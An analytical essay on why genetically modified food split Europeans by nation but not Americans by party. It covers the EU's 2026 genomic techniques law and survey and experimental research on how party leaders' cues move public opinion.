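In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. Supermarkets began announcing their own restrictions in March 1998, starting with Iceland, a British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace. By the spring of 1999 most large European chains had made similar announcements.

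Mohorčich attributes the speed of this change to the structure of the food business. Seed companies sell to farmers, farmers sell to processors and processors sell to supermarkets, so a campaign that frightens a few supermarkets puts pressure on every business in the chain that supplies them. Monsanto could ignore an angry shopper more easily than the loss of the processors who bought from its farmers.

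Supermarkets also had little to lose by giving in. GM ingredients made food no tastier and hardly any cheaper, so few shoppers would miss them, while a chain that kept them risked losing worried customers to a competitor. Gaskell says that most chains withdrew the ingredients more to protect their competitive position than for safety. But shoppers took the withdrawal as evidence that the ingredients were dangerous. In his British focus groups, the reaction was, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

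The last step was the halt in EU approvals. The Scientist's *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* dates its start to 1998, while Mohorčich gives 1998 in one place and 1999 in another. The date is easy to confuse because the halt was never a law. New approvals stopped in 1998, and in June 1999 five national governments openly refused to accept any more. Approvals needed the support of enough member states that a determined minority could block them for the whole EU.

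Mohorčich dates the end of the halt to 2004, but lifting it made little difference to farmers. The only GM crop approved for growing after that was Amflora, a potato, in 2010. It was soon off the market, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

### Nation, party or neither

In 1999, views of GM food differed considerably by nationality. Among Greeks who had made up their minds, opponents outnumbered supporters by almost six to one, while among the Dutch, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one. The reasons for these differences are less clear.

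Neither wealth nor food culture explains well why some European countries opposed genetically modified crops more than others. Gaskell thought wealth might be part of the reason, because people in rich countries can be choosier about progress. That fits Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Luxembourg, which were rich and hostile, and Spain and Portugal, which were poorer and less hostile. It doesn't fit the Netherlands, which was rich and the least hostile, or Greece, which was one of the poorest members and the most hostile. Opposition didn't follow food culture either, since Italians and Germans were equally opposed, at 51%, but only 30% of Spaniards were. Gaskell called it "tempting but probably naïve" to explain the differences by religion or culture.

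The actions of governments and campaigners within each country may have mattered more. In Greece, an intensive national campaign led supermarkets to boycott GM foods. Germany moved the other way, from second least supportive in 1996 to the middle in 1999, when Gaskell's team ranked countries by their attitudes to biotechnology as a whole. Between those years, the German government relaxed some rules and increased its support for the industry. This would fit the idea that people take cues from elites, but two countries are too few to test it, and German opposition to GM food still rose slightly.

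Distrust of American companies is another popular explanation. Mohorčich concludes that the firms' reputation for secrecy and aggression was damaging, and Gaskell's focus groups worried that industry was too close to the governments meant to regulate it. But an American company, Genentech, had pioneered insulin made by GM bacteria, and in 1999 only 13% of Europeans with a decided opinion opposed GM medicines. People apparently tolerated both the genetic engineering and the American company when they could see the benefit.

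European opposition to GM crops mostly didn't extend to GM medicines. A purely cultural account of the controversy doesn't easily explain this, because opposition that came mainly from a general outlook on technology or business should have applied to the medicines too.

The two sides in the Eurobarometer also don't look much like rival tribes. Half of supporters and 90% of opponents agreed that GM food "threatens the natural order", and 57% of supporters agreed that it was fundamentally unnatural even if it had benefits. If the issue were identity-coded, we would expect supporters to reject a slogan so obviously associated with the other side. The two sides were further apart on dread, with 84% of opponents and 31% of supporters saying they dreaded GM food.

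The role of party is the hardest part to judge, because Gaskell reports opinion by country and not by how people voted. His figures therefore can't show whether Europe had an equivalent of the party gap. The sympathy of Christian Democrats as well as Greens is some evidence against a simple left–right split, but it concerns politicians rather than the public.

### Opinion after 1999

European opposition to GM food softened for a while. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech* reported that support rose between 1999 and 2002 in most EU countries, but not in Italy, France or the Netherlands. Most Europeans still did not support GM food.

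The recovery didn't last. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, 58% of Europeans opposed GM food, according to GMWatch's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs says new report* (2006). The EU had added ten members by then, so part of the difference from 1999 could be due to the change in countries surveyed. The next survey, in 2010, was worse for the industry. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* describes a downward trend in support since 1996, with strong support at 5%. The fall was particularly steep in Spain, the only country growing a substantial amount of GM maize.

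GMWatch campaigns against GM crops and so has a motive to pick the most negative figures, but these come from a European Commission survey. They are evidence against the idea that people get used to a technology within a few years. However, they date from 2010, so they cannot show whether Europeans have become more accepting since.

### The law on new genomic techniques

European politicians, at least, have become more accepting of some kinds of genetic modification. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law on new genomic techniques, which change a plant's own DNA at chosen points or add a gene from a plant it could have crossed with. The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* states that transgenic plants, which carry genes from unrelated species, remain under the old rules.

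The law sorts the newer plants into two categories. A category 1 plant may have only a limited number of changes, up to 80 in maize and 120 in wheat (Meunier, 2026, *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*). Companies will be able to sell it without an authorisation or a risk assessment, and only the seed will need a label. National governments won't be able to stop farmers from growing it with bans like those several of them imposed in 1997.

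Category 2 plants stay under the existing GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however few genetic changes it has. Those two traits made GM crops a success on American farms, so the law does very little for the crops Europeans were arguing about in the 1990s.

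It came into force on 16 July 2026 (Shaw, 2026), but most of it applies only from July 2028. The European Commission spent September collecting evidence for the detailed rules it still has to write.

National governments approved the text in April. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026). The six opponents form an unbroken block on the map. Austria was still opposed thirty years after its public was first found to be the most hostile in the EU, while Greece and France had dropped their opposition.

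The division looked quite different in the European Parliament, where members sit by political group rather than by country. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024) records an early vote on the law, which passed by 336 to 238. On 17 June 2026 members voted on a series of amendments to the final text, many of them meant to bring back labels, safety checks or limits on patents. One of these failed by 269 to 357, according to HowTheyVote.eu's 2026 page of the same title. The table counts a vote against that amendment as a vote for the law.

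| Group | For the law, April 2024 | Against the amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 3% | 5% |
| Greens | 0% | 9% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 41% | 21% |
| Renew (centrist) | 86% | 84% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 77% | 85% |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 54% | 73% |
| Patriots for Europe (far right; Identity and Democracy in 2024) | 92% | 78% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | – | 8% |

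The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) notes that Parliament's president declared the law approved after the amendments failed.

This is close to a left–right split, apart from the small far-right group in the last row. Party also mattered more than nationality in June 2026. Among the ten countries with the most members voting, the share against the amendment ran from 41% in Germany to 86% in Sweden, a much narrower range than between the groups. National loyalties had been more visible two years earlier, when Polish members, most of whom sat with the right or centre-right, opposed the law by 32 to 6.

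*Deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (Noisette, 2026) describes the same pattern in January, when Parliament's environment committee backed the law by 59 to 24. All 24 members from the European People's Party voted in favour and all five Greens voted against. Nationality helped to explain who broke with their political group. The Socialists who supported the law came from countries such as Spain and Sweden, and the conservatives who didn't were Greek or Polish. Noisette and Meunier both write for Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GM crops, but the vote counts are public.

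These votes don't show whether members thought the plants were safe, because the groups had other concerns. The Socialists' speaker complained about a few multinationals controlling agriculture, and the Greens' speaker about consumer choice and American and Chinese companies. Noisette reports that Europe of Sovereign Nations wanted each country to decide for itself. Members of a group also vote together partly because their leaders tell them to, so the split among politicians may well be sharper than any split among their voters.

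There were some signs of the contempt that Dan Kahan blames for turning a risk into a marker of group identity. Speaking for the Patriots, Silvia Sardone called for an end to a campaign of manipulation by the "environmental Taliban". But she also said that the Patriots "remain opposed" to GM organisms, and that the new techniques were entirely different.

Many on the right evidently agree with that distinction. In February 2026 Parliament objected to the authorisation of a GM maize by 462 votes to 169, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). HowTheyVote.eu also shows that it objected to another in July by 460 to 189, only weeks after passing the new law. Such objections don't bind the Commission, so they are an easy way to please voters. But at least 116 of the votes for the July objection must have come from the right, because the Left, the Greens,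 the Socialists and the centrists of Renew had only 312 seats between them early in the year, and another 32 members belonged to no group.

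## Why genetically modified food did not split Americans by party

About half of Americans tell pollsters that GM food is worse for their health than other food, and Democrats and Republicans have said so at almost the same rate. The usual explanations of why Americans accepted GM crops, such as trust in food regulators, address why the US differed from Europe, but they do much less to explain why the parties agree.

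### How the parties answered

In September 2012 Dan Kahan asked 800 Americans to rate the seriousness of various dangers from 0 to 7. He reported for the Cultural Cognition Project that they rated GM food 4.3 on average, higher than nuclear power (4.0), global warming (3.9) and guns (2.9).

But the average rating for global warming hid a deep division. Egalitarian communitarians rated it the most serious danger, and hierarchical individualists took the opposite view. Both groups put GM food somewhere in the middle.

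Kahan measured the political division over climate more exactly in a 2014 survey, described in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015). He combined party and ideology into one left–right score and compared it with people's ratings of the risk from global warming. The correlation was −0.65, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 would mean that worry fell in a perfect straight line as conservatism rose. A straight-line fit to the political score therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings (0.65 squared).

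His equivalent graph for GM food was nearly flat. *Science literacy doesn't change minds about GMOs* (2015), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops, describes it as having "but a small slope" from liberal to conservative.

Kahan did once find a link with politics, in the 2010 General Social Survey, a long-running national study. Asked how dangerous modifying the genes of crops was for the environment, conservatives were slightly less worried than liberals. He reported for the Cultural Cognition Project that the correlation was −0.12, so politics accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in answers. One of his readers suggested that people had inferred from the word "environment" which answer suited their side. Kahan found this persuasive, since questions about eating GM food had shown no such link.

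The table compares Republicans' and Democrats' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The figures come from *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015), *The New Food Fights* (2016) and *Public Perspectives on Food Risks* (2018), except for the climate result, which comes from Pew's 2014 survey. A minus sign in the last column means that more Republicans than Democrats agreed.

| Statement | Survey year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
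|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is warming mainly because of human activity | 2014 | 71% | 27% | +44 |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 2014 | 23% | 39% | −16 |
| GM food is worse for health | 2016 | 40% | 39% | +1 |
| GM food is worse for health | 2018 | 47% | 52% | −5 |
| GM food will very likely harm the population's health | 2018 | 25% | 21% | +4 |
| GM food will very likely cause environmental problems | 2018 | 24% | 18% | +6 |
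| Everyday food additives pose a serious health risk | 2018 | 56% | 43% | +13 |

The 2018 gap of −5, with Republicans now the more worried party, may be noise rather than the start of a trend. The survey's margin of error implies a design effect of about 2. If roughly 1,100 people from each party answered, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points on that question. Democrats were the more worried party on the survey's other two GM questions.

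The larger party gaps over pesticides and additives show that Pew's food questions could detect a party difference when there was one.

Another way to judge these numbers is to ask how well a stranger could guess someone's party from their answer. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On the 2018 figures, the chance that someone who calls GM food worse for health is a Republican is

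52 / (52 + 47) ≈ 53%

That is barely better than a coin toss. By the same calculation, someone who blames humans for global warming has a 72% chance of being a Democrat.

Knowing more science widens the gap between left and right on climate change, but it didn't on GM food. In the 2014 data Kahan reported for the Cultural Cognition Project, people with higher science scores were less worried about GM food whether they leaned left or right. The effect was tiny, with science scores accounting for less than 2% of the variation.

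The General Social Survey is again a partial exception. In another analysis for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan found that conservative Republicans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community were 18 points less likely to see GM crops as dangerous than those with hardly any. Among people on the left, the difference was only 3 points. But the margins of error were 15 and 12 points, respectively, so the contrast between the two groups has a margin of about 19 points and could easily be due to chance.

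### Did people have real opinions about it?

Kahan explains the missing party gap by saying that "ordinary Americans don't have any opinions on GM foods." He argues that they eat huge amounts of GM food without knowing it, and make up an answer when a pollster asks about it. He criticised Pew for overemphasising the difference between scientists and the public on GM food, because he thought the public's answers measured almost nothing.

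A good deal of evidence supports him. In 2016, 26% of Americans said they were not sure how GM food affected health, and when interviewers pressed them for a leaning, most said it was no better or worse than other food. About half of Americans told Pew Research Center that they ate little or no GM food, although at the time GM seed produced more than 90% of American soybeans and maize, and most processed food contained at least one GM ingredient.

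The share of Americans calling GM food worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Between the two surveys, Pew rewrote the introduction to its questions to explain that the technique "adds genes from other organisms". Among people who knew little science, the share calling GM food worse rose from 29% to 52%, while among those who knew a lot it hardly moved, from 37% to 38%. People who took both surveys shifted by as much as the public overall, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Pew also notes that the surveys differed in what else they asked. Whatever the cause, people who knew little science did not hold very firm opinions, since their answers moved 23 points in two years, perhaps because of one sentence.

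Still, Kahan overstates his case. The worry persisted. *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (Funk, 2020) reports that 51% called GM food worse for health in October 2019. Some people also did have opinions. In 2016, 16% of Americans said they cared a great deal about the issue. Three-quarters of them thought GM food was worse for health, and 74% had bought food labelled GM-free, compared with 26% of people who cared little.

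The minority who cared a great deal about GM food did not come disproportionately from one party. They made up 16% of both Democrats and Republicans in 2016, and 24% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans two years later. If the parties had agreed only because people hadn't thought about the issue, those who had thought about it should have leaned toward one side. So weak opinions explain why the overall numbers are so changeable, but something else must explain why people with strong opinions didn't sort themselves by party.

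### What does predict an American's view

Sex predicts Americans' views on GM food much better than party does. In 2019, 58% of women and 42% of men called GM food worse for health. In a statistical model of Pew's 2014 survey that held other characteristics constant, men had a 50% chance of calling GM food safe and women had a 32% chance. In the same model, people who thought scientists understood the health effects of GM food were 24 percentage points more likely to call it safe than people who didn't.

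In that model, people who neither belonged to a party nor leaned towards one were 21 points less likely than Democrats to call GM food safe, while Republicans didn't differ significantly from Democrats. If suspicion of GM food were a sign of party membership, people without a party should not have been the most suspicious.

Religious practice matters too. *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*, from the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, uses the 2006 General Social Survey. About one in three liberals and one in three conservatives said they would not eat GM food. But 38% of people who prayed every day said so, compared with 18% of those who prayed less often.

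Many opponents of genetically modified food seem to think it is wrong whatever its consequences. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% of their American sample opposed it (*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, 2016). They asked these opponents whether it should be banned however large the benefits and however small the risks, and 71% said yes, which is 45% of the whole sample. These moral absolutists were also more easily disgusted than other people, and the thought of eating GM food disgusted them more.

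The 45% may be too high. It is about twice the share of Americans who told Pew in 2018 that they cared a great deal about GM food, and it is easy to agree with a stern sentence in a questionnaire. Researchers also dispute the role of disgust. Kahan and Joseph Hilgard (2016), in *The Impact of Pathogen-Disgust Sensitivity on Vaccine and GM Food Risk Perceptions*, found that the usual disgust questionnaire also predicts fear of things like carjacking, so it may partly measure how anxious people are in general. But the main finding fits the prayer figures and suggests a reason the parties didn't divide. A religious conservative who dislikes tampering with nature and a liberal who dislikes Monsanto will both tell a pollster that they don't want GM food.

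Opponents also tend to overrate what they know. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the more extreme people's opposition was, the lower they scored on a test of science and genetics and the higher they rated their own understanding of GM food. The team found the same pattern in France and Germany, but not for views on climate change.

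Pew's surveys found a similar pattern. In 2018, people who knew a lot of science were the least likely to say GM food was worse for health. But in 2019, people who had heard a lot about GM food were more likely to say so (55%) than those who had heard nothing (39%). Hearing about GM food is evidently quite different from knowing biology, perhaps because much of what people hear comes from campaigners and "GMO-free" labels.

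People who worry about GM food differ from others more in their trust of companies than in their trust of scientists. In the 2016 survey, only 21% of those who cared a great deal about GM food had at least some trust in what food industry leaders said about it, compared with 48% of those who cared little. The two groups trusted scientists about equally, but half of the concerned group thought researchers' desire to help their industries influenced GM findings most of the time, compared with 22% of the unconcerned. Distrust might cause the worry or result from it, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

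Reassurance from experts doesn't reliably persuade people that GM food is safe. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk and a colleague showed people statements from bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences saying that it was. Lusk (2016) recalls in *pew surveys on consumers and food science* that about a third of those who already thought GM food unsafe came to think it even less safe, and that the largest group ignored the statements. Lusk sees this as the motivated reasoning that Kahan describes. If so, people can defend a belief stubbornly even when their party has no position on it.

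### Why Americans kept eating it

American regulators decided early on to treat GM crops much like any others. Under a 1986 framework, existing agencies judged a product by its characteristics, while Europe's 1990 rules applied to anything made by genetic modification. The two approaches still differed in 2018, when the US Department of Agriculture said it would exempt some gene-edited plants from its GM rules because breeders could have produced them by traditional methods. A few months later, the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops counted as GM.

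The American approach needed no new law, so members of Congress never had to vote on whether to allow GM food. That probably helped keep the subject out of party politics. Regulators may also have had an easy time because so few Americans objected. Mohorčich puts American support for GM organisms at 73% in 1995.

Trust in food regulators is another popular explanation. Between 2007 and 2019, Gallup found that around 70% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the safety of the food supply under federal regulation, according to Health Care News' *Fewer Americans than ever confident in food safety regulations* (2025). These figures begin more than a decade after GM food reached the shops, so they can't show that trust led people to accept it. Most Americans also told Pew in 2014 that GM food was unsafe, so people evidently can trust regulators in general and still suspect a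 particular food.

The United States also had no mad cow scandal in the 1990s, but it later had a scare about GM food itself, which is a better test of whether scares turn people against it. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a maize engineered to kill insects and approved only for animal feed, in taco shells sold in supermarkets. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. If scares turned Europeans against GM food, StarLink should have turned Americans against it too.

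The StarLink scare doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Americans' willingness to buy modified food. Mohorčich gives poll results on foods modified for insect resistance, the trait StarLink had. The share of Americans more likely to buy such food was 51% in 1999, 58% in 2001 and 54% in 2002. A scare may do lasting damage only where people already think the authorities have lied to them, as many British people did after mad cow disease. If so, trust in regulators would matter more after all, but one scare in one country isn't enough evidence to tell.

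American shoppers were eating GM ingredients before most of them had heard any argument about GM food. The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, and much of the American harvest went into oil, starch, syrup and animal feed. By the time European opposition made the news, an American food company that wanted to avoid GM ingredients would have had to change much of what it sold.

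However, activists had begun campaigning long before then, and Jeremy Rifkin was attacking genetic engineering in the 1970s. Companies' hiding of GM food also doesn't fully explain why Americans accepted it. People bought the Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in 1994 with a label that described the genetic engineering and gave a telephone number for questions. The tomato failed because its maker, Calgene, was bad at the fruit business, and staff had to unload some shipments with shovels.

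Campaigners did win in America where they could pressure a few large buyers. Farmers gave up GM potatoes after restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns over their French fries. GM wheat, rice and melons were also abandoned, despite successful trials. America therefore differed less from Europe than its GM acreage suggests. GM crops did best as animal feed and ingredients, which shoppers never saw.

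All of this helps explain why GM crops succeeded in the United States, but not why they didn't divide the parties, since a technology can succeed in a country and still do that, as guns have. The obvious explanation is that no national party leader made GM food a cause. Farm states elect senators from both parties, and neither party had much to gain from frightening people about maize.

The explanation that politicians stayed out of the GM debate fits the evidence better than Kahan's theory that contemptuous arguments turn a risk into a group marker. The debate had plenty of contempt. Opponents talked about "Frankenfood", and the journalist William Saletan called the campaign against GM crops a "leftist war on science". Kahan himself, quoted by NCSE, said that interest groups kept trying to start an American culture war over GM food and "just can't manage" it, and that why they failed was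 a really interesting question. Perhaps contempt divides people by party only when politicians repeat it. But politicians may have stayed out because they could see that their voters weren't divided, in which case their silence resulted from the agreement rather than causing it.

### The fight over labels

GM food came closest to ordinary party politics in the fight over labelling. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops. The state Democratic Party endorsed it and the state Republican Party opposed it. It led comfortably in early polls. Opponents, with Monsanto the largest donor, then spent about $46 million against the supporters' roughly $9 million, mostly arguing that labels would raise grocery bills and that the measure was full of strange exemptions. It lost by 51.4% to 48.6%.

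Barack Obama won 60% of the vote in California on the same day. So at least a fifth of his voters must have rejected the measure or left it blank, even if all of its support came from them. The party's endorsement evidently didn't persuade all of its voters. But a state party's recommendation on a measure far down a long ballot is a weak cue, and many people probably never noticed it. The measure was also about requiring labels, so a voter who thought GM food was perfectly safe could have supported it.

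Vermont passed its own labelling law, which took effect in July 2016. Food companies worried about having to follow different rules in each state, and Congress quickly passed a national standard that preempted Vermont's law, meaning that it overrode the law and stopped states from making their own on the subject. The national standard required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them do so through a code that shoppers had to scan. Critics called it the DARK Act, for "Deny Americans the Right to Know".

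The main Senate sponsors of the 2016 GM food labeling law were Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat. The House passed it by 306 to 117, which would have required about 60 Democratic votes even if every Republican had supported it. Scientific American's *How well do Americans understand the science of GMOs and organic foods* notes that President Obama signed it that year. Americans who looked to party leaders for guidance on GM food in 2016 would have seen a Democratic president and a Republican Congress on the same side. The bill's opponents, such as Bernie Sanders, were mostly to the left of both.

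### Is "Make America Healthy Again" changing this?

Food has since become the focus of a political movement, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA). Its leader, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a former Democrat and long-standing critic of pesticides and GM crops who became Donald Trump's health secretary in 2025. Suspicion of industrial food used to be slightly more common among Democrats, judging by the 2018 figures on additives. With Kennedy in office, a Republican administration was promoting it, which could in principle make it more common among Republicans.

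*Tracking Public Perceptions of MAHA* (Kalaitzandonakes, Coppess and Ellison, 2025) compares the May and August 2025 rounds of the Gardner Food and Agricultural Policy Survey to show how quickly people took sides on the movement. Each round surveys about 1,000 Americans online. The percentages cover only people who had already heard of MAHA, about two-thirds of the sample.

| Response | Democrats, May | Democrats, August | Republicans, May | Republicans, August |
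|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive about MAHA | 33% | 17% | 60% | 58% |
| MAHA reflects my values about food | 63% | 53% | 93% | 91% |
| MAHA reflects my values about agriculture | 64% | 48% | 91% | 90% |
| MAHA reflects my values about medicines | 60% | 39% | 88% | 81% |

The party gap in "very positive" answers widened from −27 to −41 points in three months, making it almost as wide as the 2014 gap on climate change. The fall among Democrats is too large to be sampling error, even with only about 250 of them answering each time. Their agreement fell most on medicines and least on food, so Kennedy's views on vaccines and drugs may have put them off more than what he said about diet.

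But all of these questions include the movement's name. A Democrat who dislikes Kennedy can say that MAHA doesn't reflect their values about food and still want fewer chemicals in it. When pollsters leave out the name, the parties look much more alike. *MAHA Health Concerns Resonate Broadly but Lag Behind Health Care Costs* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, reports on a survey of 1,343 adults in April 2026. Support for MAHA followed party closely, with Republicans making up 52% of the voters who backed it and Democrats 15%. Yet 75% of all adults said chemical additives in food were not regulated enough, and 64% said the same about pesticides, with majorities in every party.

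Other pollsters found similar agreement. *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 74% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted to ban "forever chemicals", which break down very slowly, from drinking water. Ipsos' *Boycotts in America* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both wanted the government to do more on food safety. According to KFF, voters don't strongly associate the subject with either party. On additives and pesticides, 31% trusted Democrats more, 27% trusted Republicans more, and 31% trusted neither.

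MAHA supporters aren't especially afraid of their food, either. In June 2025, farmdoc daily, which publishes the Gardner results, reported that 76% of people with a positive view of MAHA agreed that the American food system produces safe food.

Partisanship may affect trust in regulators more than it affects fear of chemicals. By August 2025, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to keep food safe had fallen to 53%, the lowest Gallup had recorded, and Democrats accounted for most of the latest drop. They may have been reacting to who was running the agencies. If so, confidence could recover under a Democratic president even if no one's views on food changed.

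The Gardner questions on MAHA and KFF's published findings do not cover GM food. Kennedy's commission also did not include it in May 2025 among its four causes of childhood disease, which were poor diet, environmental chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medicine. Pew's party figures for GM food date from 2018, seven years before Kennedy took office, so these polls could have missed a gap that opened since then. If MAHA is turning GM food into a party issue, Republicans should now be more worried about it than Democrats by clearly more than the doubtful 5 points of 2018, and the change should have come after Kennedy joined Trump.

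## How party leaders' positions move public opinion

If GM food stayed out of party politics because politicians left it alone, voters would presumably have followed their party's leaders if those leaders had taken sides. Political scientists have found on many other issues that leaders do move their supporters, but by less than people often suppose, and sometimes move their opponents in the other direction.

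### From the leader to the voter

The standard account comes from John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). According to *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, Zaller held that people depend on politicians and the media for their political views and mostly don't work through complicated issues on their own. In this account, a leader takes a position, the news reports it, supporters who follow the news learn it, and some of them adopt it.

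In its simplest form, the chance that a message changes someone's mind is

*r* × *a*

where *r* is the chance that the person hears the message and understands it, and *a* is the chance that they accept it once they have. Attentive people have a high *r*. But they are also better at noticing when a message comes from the wrong side, so for those messages their *a* is low. The invented figures below show what happens when only Republican leaders speak up about a risk.

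| Voter | Hears it (*r*) | Accepts it (*a*) | Changes view (*r* × *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Republican | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Attentive Democrat | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Inattentive Republican | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Inattentive Democrat | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The message pushes attentive Republicans and Democrats 20 points apart, but inattentive ones only 2. This closely resembles Dan Kahan's finding that the gap between left and right on climate change grows with science literacy. But people in this example differ only in how much they have heard about politics and which politicians they trust, and none of them is protecting a group identity. If leaders of both parties gave the same message, attentive people on both sides would move together.

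A rival to Zaller's account is that voters choose leaders who already agree with them. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) using surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent in a campaign. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes. If policy views drive votes, people who learned of the plan and disliked it should have stopped supporting Bush. Lenz found that voters who learned where the candidates stood mostly kept supporting the same candidate and changed their opinion of the policy.

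### Where the chain breaks

Supporters have no clear position to follow when party leaders say nothing or contradict one another in public. Even a clear position can fail to move opinion if few people are paying attention, as may have happened when California's Democrats endorsed labels for genetically modified food.

According to work by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, cited in *Who Gets to Come In?*, cues work best on complex issues and on people who know little about politics or aren't much involved in it. This seems to contradict Zaller, who argues that attentive people move first. Both can be true if uninformed people are the most willing to follow a leader but the least likely to hear what the leader thinks. A survey experiment that tells everyone the leader's position sets *r* close to 1, so it will find large effects among people who would rarely hear that position in ordinary life.

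Strong prior opinions also weaken a leader's cue, but only when the cue goes against the party's traditional position. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* tested positions attributed to Donald Trump and found that people were less willing to follow him away from their party's traditional position, such as a Republican supporting a liberal policy, when they considered the issue personally important. When the cue matched the party's traditional position, it had more influence on people who cared about the issue.

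People also relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, according to *Policy over party* (2026), a NOMIS Foundation report on research by Ryan McKay and a colleague. Urging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Clear information about AI risk is hard to get because the subject is technical and experts disagree, and few voters could describe any of the policies on offer.

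### Experiments with borrowed leaders

Party and ideology are hard to separate in America because Republican leaders usually take conservative positions and Democratic leaders liberal ones. A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may be following him or may just be conservative. Trump's 2016 campaign let researchers separate the two, because he took different positions at different times on abortion, guns, the minimum wage, climate change and several other issues.

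Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used Trump's real statements. One group read that Trump supported a liberal policy and then gave their own opinion. For example, one question, reproduced in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, began by telling people that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Another group read his conservative statements, and a control group answered the same questions without seeing his name.

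Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The result for conservatives is surprising because they should be the hardest to talk into a liberal policy. Barber and Pope concluded that for many of them the label expresses loyalty to a group more than a set of principles.

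Older experiments suggested that party loyalty could outweigh nearly everything else. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed students a news article about a welfare plan, and changing which party backed the plan moved their opinions more than changing the plan from generous to stringent. But Cohen used small groups of students picked for their strong political views, so the results are a poor guide to the average voter.

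The best evidence that loyalty has limits comes from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They took 24 current policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, and tested whether a message persuaded people less once they knew that their own leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. In symbols,

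opinion = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃(*C* × *M*)

where *C* is 1 if the person sees the leader's position and *M* is 1 if they read the argument against it. If loyalty makes people deaf to arguments, *b*₃ should cancel much of *b*₂.

Learning a party leader's position "certainly did influence partisans' attitudes", David Rand told MIT Sloan (2023), but it did not make people ignore or discount the arguments on the other side. Rand wrote in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. The result held across a wide range of issues and types of people. Brailey and Kelly reran the analysis with extra checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result.

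This is consistent with Barber and Pope's results, since they never tested what happens when people also read an argument. It weakens the bleaker view in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) that voters may follow party signals "mechanically". But Tappin's team told people only the leader's position. Outside the experiment, friendly television hosts would normally add supporting arguments, night after night.

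These experiments also mostly measured views on policy, which leaders may find easier to change than beliefs about facts. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, is a slightly closer comparison to AI because few people have a settled opinion about it. The study *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied the party of the person giving the information. People rated their support for the technology and their trust in the messenger from 0 to 10.

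| Rating | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' support | 3.48 | 3.85 |
| Democrats' support | 5.54 | 5.95 |
| Republicans' trust in messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 |
| Democrats' trust in messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 |

The messenger's party moved trust by more than a point but support by only about 0.4. Because support shifted in opposite directions in the two parties, the gap between their averages was about 0.8 points wider with a Democratic messenger (5.95 − 3.48, or 2.47) than with a Republican one (5.54 − 3.85, or 1.69). Most of the gap was present with either messenger.

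### How climate change became partisan

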